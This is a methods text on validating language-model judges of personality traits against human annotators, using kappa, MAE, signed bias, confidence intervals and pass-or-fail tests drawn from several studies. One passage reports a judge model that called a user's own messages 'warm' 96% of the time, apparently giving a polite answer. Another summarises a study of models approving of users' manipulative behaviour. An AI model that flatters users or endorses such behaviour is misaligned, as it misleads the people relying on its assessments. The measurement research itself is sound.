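A team that doubts a judge's middle scores can avoid using them. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* compares how people and a language model relate hundreds of traits to one another. The researchers needed answers that clearly showed one end of a trait, such as cowardly or brave, so they had GPT-4.1-mini score each answer from 0 to 100 and kept only those within about 30 points of the intended end.

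To test this filter, four annotators labelled 100 answers from ten randomly chosen traits. For each answer they picked one end of the trait, the other end, or "hard to say", without knowing which end the researchers had intended or what the judge had scored. The annotators' most common choice became the reference label, and a tie counted as "hard to say". Besides the recall of 82% and precision of 79% mentioned earlier, the filter kept 37% of the answers in which people did not see the intended trait. Those rates correspond to roughly these counts:

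| Reference label | Filter kept | Filter discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended end of the trait | 51 | 11 | 62 |
| Other end, or "hard to say" | 14 | 24 | 38 |

Keeping every answer would have given a precision of 62%, because the model usually followed its instructions. The filter raised precision to 79%, cutting the share of unsuitable answers among those kept from 38% to 21%.

Most of the remaining mistakes were mild. Among the answers the filter kept, people found 15% unclear and only 6% to show the opposite trait. The researchers also averaged many answers for each trait, so a few unclear ones would do little harm. When they kept only answers within 10 points of the intended end, the correlation between the human and model trait structures hardly changed, going from 0.86 to 0.85. (This test used only answers that had already passed the first filter, so it can't show what the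 filter wrongly threw away.)

Pairs of annotators chose the same label 76% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 73% of the time, which the researchers describe as the human level. By the limits in the previous section, when two people match on 76% of answers, the best possible judge would match one person on between 76% and 87%. This judge does nearly as well as another person but falls below what a judge could achieve. The annotators gave labels instead of numbers, so the check provides no MAE for the scores from 0 to 100, and the filter was designed not to need one.

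### Warmth and competence at four levels and at two

Researchers can also merge rating levels after collecting people's ratings. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three small language models write messages to a chatbot in the voice of a user with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". Annotators then compared two messages, one written to be high and the other low in either warmth or competence. They rated which showed more of that quality on a four-point scale, from much more in the first message to much more in the second. Merging the two points on each side leaves only the choice of message.

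All four annotators rated the same 60 pairs, which makes it possible to see what the merging did to their agreement.

| Agreement among annotators | Four levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Kappa, average of the six pairs of annotators | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Kappa, lowest pair | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Kappa, highest pair | 0.65 | 0.97 |

The annotators usually agreed about which message was warmer or more competent, but often disagreed about how much. Merging the levels nearly doubled kappa but changed alpha only slightly, probably because this kappa was unweighted, while alpha already counted "much warmer" against "slightly warmer" as a small disagreement. Reporting only the rise in kappa would make the original ratings look much worse than they were.

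These pairs had the same weakness as the persona-vector pairs, since one message was always meant to score high on the trait and the other low. If annotators struggle to agree on the size of an obvious difference, they will probably struggle more with two messages of similar warmth.

After merging, the annotators' choices agreed with the traits in the instructions at a kappa of 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence. This comparison involves no automated judge. Like the confusion matrices in Molchanova and colleagues' study, it tests whether the text shows the trait requested in the prompt.

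Deas and McKeown did use the models as judges in another experiment. They gave each model the messages it had written and asked whether the author was warm or cold. When the question was about "me", as if the user had written the message, Llama 3.1 8B answered "warm" 96% of the time and matched the intended trait on 52% of the messages. When the question was about "the author of the following text", it answered "warm" 53% of the time and matched 81%. With the first wording the model was close to a constant judge, perhaps because it was producing a polite answer for the user. A larger and newer model might be less sensitive to wording, but this result is a good reason to validate a judge with the exact prompt it will use.

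### Whether a trait applies, and which answer shows more of it

In the rubric behind the market example, "cannot tell" was a separate answer from 0. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for pairs. Its toolkit measures which traits people reward when they choose the better of two chatbot answers. A language model picks the answer that shows more of a trait, such as friendliness, or marks that both or neither do.

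The toolkit then calculates relevance, the share of pairs in which the model picked one answer. It also calculates kappa on those pairs alone, to measure how often the model picked the answer people preferred. Findeis and colleagues call the product of these two numbers "strength".

| Trait | Pairs with a pick, out of 10,000 | Kappa | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More offensive | 70 | 0.74 | 0.005 |
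| More structured formatting | 7,082 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

One answer was more offensive than the other in fewer than 1% of pairs, but judging by kappa alone, people seem to reward offensiveness far more than tidy formatting. Strength puts the two traits in a more sensible order, but strength alone doesn't show how closely a trait is linked to preferences. A strength of 0.17 could come from a common trait with a weak link or a rarer trait with a strong one. This is a reason to report how often a trait judge gave a score as well as how accurate its scores were.

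Relevance can understate how often a trait applies. If two answers are equally friendly, the model may choose "both", and the pair counts against relevance just as if neither answer were friendly. The picks are categories with no numerical distance between them, so MAE can't be calculated. Kappa here compares a trait with people's preferences, so a low value doesn't mean that the judge misread the trait. Checking for misreadings would require human picks for the same trait, which Findeis and colleagues collected separately and used to choose their judge.

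The toolkit's version of kappa sets chance agreement at 50% because the toolkit shuffles the order of the two answers before the model sees them. Ordinary kappa estimates chance from how often each side picks the first or second answer in the stored data, so the storage order can distort the result. In one dataset, 77% of people's choices were stored second. Using ordinary kappa there shrank the strength of "more concise" from −0.29 to −0.06, even though the choices were the same.

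### A judge that matches people as well as they match each other

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between a judge and individual people in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They studied what happens when a user tells a chatbot to answer as, say, a cardiologist. Their judge, a large Qwen model, marked each answer against a pass-or-fail checklist, and the share of items passed became a score from 1 to 5. Three people did the same for 100 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair written with the persona and one without, making 2,443 checklist judgements in total.

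The judge's kappas with the three people were 0.693, 0.596 and 0.700, while the kappa between people was 0.619. The judge therefore agreed with two of the three people better than people agreed with one another. This comparison is fair because it uses each person's ratings rather than the majority rating.

The judge could probably still improve. Its average kappa was 0.66, and under the previous section's assumptions, the best possible judge would reach about 0.79 (√0.619).

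The overall kappa also covers qualities on which the judge's agreement with people varied widely. Agreement was high on expert depth, correct facts, complete procedures and how well the answer reflected the persona's perspective. It was low on whether the tone suited the task and whether the style stayed consistent, which are arguably closer to personality traits than facts or procedures are. Ji and colleagues sensibly treated their results on tone and consistency as descriptions, not measurements.

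Ji and colleagues also had Gemini, GPT and Claude models rescore 200 pairs of answers, and the results show the limits of even a good kappa. Every model's scores confirmed that personas made answers more expert and more complete. But the scores conflicted on whether personas made answers more or less factually correct, even though the original judge had agreed well with people on correctness.

This can happen because the study's conclusion depends on a small difference between two sets of answers. Suppose a judge makes no mistakes on answers written without a persona, but wrongly passes 5% of the items in answers written with a persona, perhaps because they sound more authoritative. Its overall agreement with people falls by only 2.5 percentage points, but the measured difference between the two sets is off by 5 points. Across the eight models in the study, the original judge's estimates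 of the effect of personas on factual correctness ranged from −4.6 to +9.1 points, so a 5-point error could easily reverse a result.

Such an error can't be detected from kappa or from the rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 that Ji and colleagues report for the 1-to-5 scores. Signed bias, calculated separately for answers with and without a persona, would show it directly.

### Good agreement with a steady bias

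A judge with a respectable agreement coefficient can also be more biased on one trait than on others. Language models that score essays have reached quadratic kappas near 0.6 against human markers while consistently scoring grammar and conventions too harshly. A student whose essay gets a fair overall mark could still receive misleading feedback on grammar.

Quadratic kappa penalizes a difference in means, but it mixes that penalty with ordinary disagreement. In an invented example with two judges, people's marks and both judges' marks each have a standard deviation of one point, and the errors are normally distributed.

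| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Signed bias | 0 | −0.70 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| MAE | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| MAE after correcting the bias | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Judges A and B have the same quadratic kappa but need different fixes. A has no bias to remove, so it needs a better rubric or a better model. B has the higher MAE, but adding 0.7 to each of its marks would make it clearly the better judge. This correction requires measuring the bias for each trait separately, because if a judge marks grammar too low and ideas too high, the errors could cancel out in an average over all traits.

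A grouped confusion matrix would help show which essays B scores too low. If B's errors were mostly middle essays scored low, and its scores for strong essays were correct, adding 0.7 to every score would make the strong essays' scores too high.

### Agreement among judges

Researchers sometimes treat agreement among language models as a sign that the models' scores are accurate. Feng and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the same steered answers from 0 to 100. For every steering vector and strength, the three models' average scores were within 3.4 points of one another. They take this as strong evidence that the results are objective and not due to one judge's bias.

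Agreement among the three judges is good evidence against a bias that only one of them has. But judges can share mistakes, like the earlier pair that correlated more closely with each other than with people. Averaging over many answers doesn't remove a shared bias.

Automated judges can agree with each other much more than they agree with people. Suppose their scores vary for three reasons: real differences in the trait as people see it (variance 1); an error that all judges share, such as mistaking length for warmth (variance 1); and each judge's own noise (variance 0.2). Suppose human labels also have noise with variance 0.2. Two judges would then correlate at 0.91 with each other but at only 0.62 with people. Averaging three judges would make the score more stable but raise its correlation with people only to about 0.64, and no number of judges could raise it above 0.65.

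For Feng and colleagues' data, the experts' ratings make such a large shared error unlikely, at least on the scale from 1 to 5. The human ratings justify confidence in the judges, and agreement between the models adds little further support.

Judges that agree on strongly steered text may still disagree on ordinary answers. Findeis and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each compare newer chatbots with GPT-4o on 40 traits. The two judges reached the same conclusion (more of the trait, less of it, or no significant difference) about 78% of the time for Claude and GPT models and 68% of the time for Gemini models. They rarely reached significant results in opposite directions, but the gap could be wide when they did. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged Gemini 2.5 Pro much more polite than GPT-4o, with a strength of +0.47, while Claude Haiku judged it less polite, at −0.22. A third language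 model could break the tie, but only people's comparisons of the same answers could show which judge was closer to what people consider polite.

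## How many ratings does a validation need, and what should it report?

A validation needs enough texts to rule out chance as the reason for its result. About 100 are often enough for an overall comparison between an automated judge and human annotators, but checking a rare rating level or detecting a small bias can take several hundred. The report should give an uncertainty interval for each main figure and account for every excluded text.

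### What 52 replies can show

Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Company You Keep*, studied how language models reply to users who describe their own manipulative, self-important or callous behaviour. These are signs of the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4o sorted the replies into four categories: refusal, reinforcing (approving of the behaviour), corrective and ambivalent. Three annotators labelled 55 replies to check GPT-4o's labels. The researchers dropped three replies on which all the annotators disagreed, and GPT-4o matched the majority on 43 of the other 52, or 82.7%.

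Another 52 replies would have given a different percentage. A Wilson interval shows how different it could plausibly be. For a share p of n items, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Wilson interval here runs from 70% to 91%, so the judge's true error rate could be between 9% and 30%. The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For example, GPT-4o recognized all 13 refusals. The textbook formula gives an interval of 100% to 100% for that result, while Wilson's gives 77% to 100%.

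Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items. When accuracy is near 80%, about 60 items give a margin of 10 percentage points either way, and about 250 give a margin of 5.

### Dropped items and uneven sampling

As with tied votes, dropping disputed items usually makes a judge look more accurate. GPT-4o had called two of the three dropped replies corrective and one ambivalent, the labels it most often got wrong among the remaining replies. If the three count as mistakes, its accuracy falls to 78%, with an interval from 66% to 87%. Three exclusions don't change much here, but a stricter rule that kept only replies with a unanimous label would have left 28 of the 55.

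The choice of replies matters more in this study. Henestrosa and colleagues picked about 14 replies for each of GPT-4o's four labels, although it had labelled 532 replies corrective and only 32 reinforcing. The published precision and recall are enough to reconstruct the whole confusion matrix.

| Majority label | Judge: refusal | Judge: reinforcing | Judge: corrective | Judge: ambivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
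| **Refusal** | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reinforcing** | 0 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| **Corrective** | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| **Ambivalent** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The GPT-4o judge was right every time it answered "refusal" or "reinforcing", but only 8 times out of 12 when it answered "corrective", by far its most common label. Weighting each label by how often the judge used it lowers the accuracy estimate from 83% to about 69%.

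People considered two of those 12 "corrective" replies reinforcing. If the same share of all 532 were reinforcing, the judge would have missed about 89 approving replies, nearly three times as many as it found. This estimate is very rough, since the interval for 2 out of 12 runs from 5% to 45%. It may also be too high, because the sampled replies all answered prompts about mild behaviour, which models were more likely to approve of. Still, a team that wants to know how often models approve of bad behaviour should have people check many more replies labelled corrective.

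### Intervals for MAE

A bootstrap can give a confidence interval for MAE. Wilson's formula can't, because it applies to proportions and MAE is an average. The bootstrap draws n texts at random from the n texts in the validation set, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the MAE of those texts and repeats this 10,000 times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the 95% interval. For the earlier table of 100 texts, the interval is about 0.44 to 0.70 for the MAE of 0.57, and about 0.07 to 0.39 for the signed bias of +0.23.

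The same draws can provide intervals for the confusion matrix if the researcher rebuilds the matrix for each draw. An empty cell stays empty in every draw, so its interval runs from 0 to 0, and Wilson's formula is a better choice for that cell. For example, if a judge called none of 30 low texts high, the true rate could still be as high as 11%.

Each resample has to draw whole texts. If three people rate 100 texts, there are 300 pairs of human and judge scores, but the three pairs for each text share one judge score. If the judge scores a text badly, all three errors are likely to be large. Treating the pairs as independent can make the interval too narrow by a factor of up to √3, or about 1.7. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) resamples the texts first and then draws human ratings within each one, which also accounts for chance in who rated each text.

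If several texts have the same author, the bootstrap should resample whole authors rather than single texts. Suppose 20 people each wrote five of the 100 texts, and the judge's errors on two texts by the same person correlate at 0.3. The 100 texts then carry about as much information as 45 independent ones (100/(1 + 4 × 0.3)), and the interval for the MAE widens to about 0.38 to 0.76. For the same reason, Ikram and colleagues' 100 ratings of tutoring sessions should count as 10 sessions, and a bootstrap with only 10 units is unreliable.

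### A minimum for every level

A validation can have many ratings overall but very few at one level. In the table of 100 texts, people gave only 10 a score of −2, and the judge gave six of those the same score. The interval for that 60% runs from 31% to 83%, which is too wide to tell a poor judge of strongly introverted texts from a good one.

Estimating recall for one trait level to within 10 points takes about 60 texts at that level if recall is near 80%. If the level makes up 5% of the collection, a random sample would need about 1,200 texts to include that many. Oversampling texts that the judge put at the rare level takes fewer human labels, but it only measures precision directly. To estimate recall, people must also label some texts that the judge scored differently, since these include the ones it missed, and the researcher must weight the results by how common each judge score is.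 Another option is to merge the rare level with its neighbour if no decision depends on the difference.

### Finding a steady bias

A validation can detect a consistent bias from very few texts. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, looked for the smallest sample that would reveal one in each of 200 combinations of model, trait, prompt and dataset. They started with five essays, bootstrapped the average signed error, and added five essays at a time until the 95% interval excluded zero.

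They found a bias in 198 of the combinations, and the median sample needed to detect it was only 5 or 10 essays, depending on the dataset. Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar about one point too low on a five-point scale, and five essays were enough to detect that. The largest sample needed was 1,460 essays, for overall scores where the same model's average bias was only −0.05.

The number of ratings needed depends on the size of the bias relative to the spread of the errors. For an average error b and a standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval just excludes zero when n is about (1.96s/b)². The judge in the table of 100 texts has a bias of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.84, which gives about 51 texts. With that many texts, the interval would still include zero about half the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the bias and raises the number to about 103.

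Five essays are too few for a safe conclusion. If all five errors have the same sign, every bootstrap average has that sign too, so the interval must exclude zero. For an unbiased judge whose errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens 1 time in 16, which is more than the intended 5%. Checking again after every five essays makes a false alarm more likely. A team should fix the sample size in advance and test once.

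Detecting a bias also takes fewer texts than correcting it. Kucia and colleagues propose estimating each bias from a small set of human scores and subtracting it. For the judge with a bias of 0.23, estimating the bias to within 0.1 points would take about 270 texts. With fewer texts, the correction could be off by a large part of the original bias.

### Choosing the scale before the measure

All these numbers depend on the rating scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks on subjects such as toxicity, moral choices and summary quality. The researchers compared each item's average human and model scores, using an intraclass correlation that counts a constant offset as error.

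| Scale | Intraclass correlation | MAE as a share of the range | MAE in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 1.2 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 11.5 |

Agreement was highest on the scale from 0 to 5 by both measures, but the differences are small and the main results have no confidence intervals. A correlation of 0.853 from 150 items has a confidence interval of very roughly 0.80 to 0.89, which includes the correlations for the other two scales. Every rater used all three scales on the same items, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than this interval suggests. The best scale also varied by task. It was 0 to 10 for judging chatbot answers and 0 to 100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

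Which scale looked best even depended on the measure. Llama's scores had their lowest correlation with people's scores on the 0-to-10 scale, but also their lowest normalized MAE. A researcher who compared scales and measures together could pick whichever pair made the judge look best, so it's safer to choose the scale first, for reasons unrelated to the results.

Converting scores afterwards does not replace validating a judge on the scale it will use. When Li and colleagues converted models' scores from three scales to a common range, the average agreement between a model's scores on the different scales was only 0.74 for chatbot answers, compared with 0.96 for moral choices. A judge validated on a 0 to 5 scale could therefore behave differently on a 0 to 100 scale, especially on subjective questions.

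The study doesn't show that six levels are better than eleven, because raters could give fractions on every scale. For extraversion, a 0 to 5 scale also lacks a whole-number midpoint for a balanced text.

### Replacing an annotator

Several published rules turn a validation into a yes-or-no decision. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the judge passes if it represents a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each text, whether that person's score or the judge's is closer to the remaining annotators' scores. It needs at least three annotators, and the paper recommends 50 to 100 texts.

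Ines, Paul and Ruth rated the market text 0, 1 and 2, and the model rated it 2. When Ines is left out, the model is closer than she is to Paul and Ruth. When Paul is left out, he is closer than the model to Ines and Ruth, because the test squares distances for numerical scores. When Ruth is left out, she and the model tie, and a tie counts for both. After doing this for every text, the researchers test whether the model's share of wins and ties is higher than each annotator's share minus an allowance, ε. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators.

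The allowance, ε, reflects how much cheaper the judge is and can decide the result. The recommended values are 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.2 and enough texts, a judge could lose to an annotator on 45% of texts, win on 30%, tie on the rest and still succeed. Among four models tested with different values of ε, nearly all failed on nearly every dataset when ε was below 0.05, and nearly all passed when it was above 0.3.

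Skewed labels can also let a poor judge pass the test. When experts rated the factual consistency of summaries, 89% of their scores were 5. Mistral-v3 passed the test for factual consistency because it also gave mostly 5s, although its scores across all the qualities had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores. The researchers offer a weighted version of the test to reduce this constant-judge problem.

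Omar and colleagues developed a successor for studies in which different people rate different texts. It replaces one of the three human ratings on each text with the judge's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge passes if the data show that disagreement (one minus alpha) rises by less than 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.60 with only human ratings, it must stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

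In simulations with 100 items, 88% of judges that were more accurate than the annotators passed this test, as did fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On a set of images with known answers, eight of the nine model and prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

However, the allowance grows as human raters disagree more, and a judge that answered at random could pass when the raters' alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A pass can also hide poor agreement with some groups of people. On one set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed when all annotators were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups.

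### Fixed limits for kappa and bias

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) use a different rule in *Judge's Verdict*, which tested 54 models at marking answers against a reference answer. A model must first correlate at 0.80 or higher with the average human score. Its average kappa with three annotators must then be no more than one standard deviation below the annotators' average kappa with each other. Thirty-six models passed the first step and 27 passed both, including four that agreed with people unusually well.

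That standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators, and it measures how much the pairs differ, not how uncertain the judge's kappa is. If the pairs have kappas of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, a judge needs at least 0.784 to pass. If they have 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the average is the same but 0.72 is enough, so the test gets easier when the pairs differ more. The researchers also recalculated the human figures for each judge, so one model passed with a kappa of 0.753 and another failed with 0.754.

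For automated essay scoring, *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) recommends a quadratic kappa with human scores of at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters. The average machine score should also be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score, or within 0.10 for any subgroup of test takers. Separate limits for agreement and bias help because they can catch different faults. The judge in the table of 100 texts meets the 0.70 minimum with a quadratic kappa of 0.74, but its bias of 0.19 standard deviations is too large. Llama 3.1 70B's overall essay scores meet the bias limit, at 0.05 standard deviations, but their kappa of 0.60 is too low.

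The fixed threshold of 0.70 is the weak point, because quadratic kappa rises when a sample contains more extreme texts, even if the judge is no better. Sampling error can also determine whether a judge passes if a team ignores it. With 100 texts, the interval for the bias of 0.19 standard deviations runs from about 0.05 to 0.33, which is too wide to show whether the judge is within the limit.

Automated ratings that pass any of these rules can still improve, because agreement between people is not a strict ceiling. The rules also don't limit error in scale points. A team that can tolerate an average error of half a point should record that limit before the validation, then check whether the whole interval for the MAE is below it.

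### Explaining the judge's errors

A judge that fails may have a fault that a team can model and correct. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a statistical model called Bridge for this. It assumes that each text has a hidden score for how people see it, and that the judge's hidden score is a stretched and shifted version of it:

$$Z_{\text{judge}} = \beta Z_{\text{human}} + \gamma_1 x_1 + \dots + \gamma_d x_d$$

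The x's are features that might affect the judge's score, such as a text's length or how positive it sounds. Each γ is one feature's effect on that score when people's view of the text stays the same. Thresholds divide the hidden scores into the levels of the rating scale, with one set for people and another for the judge. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so Bridge, unlike MAE, doesn't assume equal steps between levels.

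To fit the model, researchers first find the probability that the judge gives each possible score to a text. They can read this from the judge's output probabilities or, if the judge reasons before scoring, estimate it by running the judge many times. They convert those probabilities into a hidden score, then use that score and the features to predict the human ratings. The fitted model gives an interval and a significance test for each γ, and a corrected prediction of how people would rate a new text.

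Suppose γ for length is 0.5 per 100 words. If people see two texts as equally extraverted but one is 200 words longer, the longer text's hidden judge score is 1.0 higher. If the shorter text had a 50% chance of scoring above some threshold, the longer one has a 73% chance. Subtracting the judge's average bias from both would not remove this gap.

Maia Polo and colleagues found that Bridge brought six judges closer to human ratings on two benchmarks, using a small number of human labels. But Bridge can only detect the effects of features included in the model, and it assumes that those effects are linear and additive. A significant γ also doesn't show whether the judges or the human raters are wrong. If judges rate long texts higher than people do, the reason may be that people skim long texts.

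### A specimen report

The example below rates extraversion on the scale from −2 to +2. It uses the 120 invented texts from the earlier grouped table and invented figures for agreement between annotators. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Finding texts on the high side of the trait |
| Judge | One fixed model version, prompt and rubric |
| Texts | 120 chosen at random, each by a different author |
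| Annotators | Three per text, with the same rubric as the judge |
| Reference label | Median of three numbers, or "cannot tell" if at least two people chose it. If only one did, a fourth person supplied the missing number |
| Texts left out | None |
| Texts with a number from both sides | 100. Only one side gave a number for 16, and neither did for 4 |
| MAE on those 100 | 0.57 points (0.44 to 0.70) |
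| MAE of always answering 0 | 0.95 (0.80 to 1.10) |
| Judge's improvement on that | 0.38 (0.18 to 0.58) |
| Signed bias | +0.23 (0.07 to 0.39) |
| Human–human MAE | 0.70 (0.60 to 0.80) |
| Judge's MAE against single annotators | 0.77 (0.66 to 0.88) |
| Cut points | −1/0 and 0/+1, fixed before anyone saw the scores |

| Human level | Judge low | Judge middle | Judge high | Judge "cannot tell" | Recall |
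|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 20 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 63% (45 to 77) |
| **Middle** | 3 | 14 | 13 | 5 | 40% (26 to 56) |
| **High** | 1 | 5 | 34 | 1 | 83% (69 to 91) |
| **Cannot tell** | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 33% (14 to 61) |

For the intended use, the report should add that the judge's precision at the high level is 67% (53 to 78), so about a third of the texts it flagged would be flagged wrongly. A team could have a person check each flagged text, or revise the rubric and validate the judge again on new texts. The last row has only 12 texts, so a team that expects many answers with no evidence of the trait should label more such answers first.
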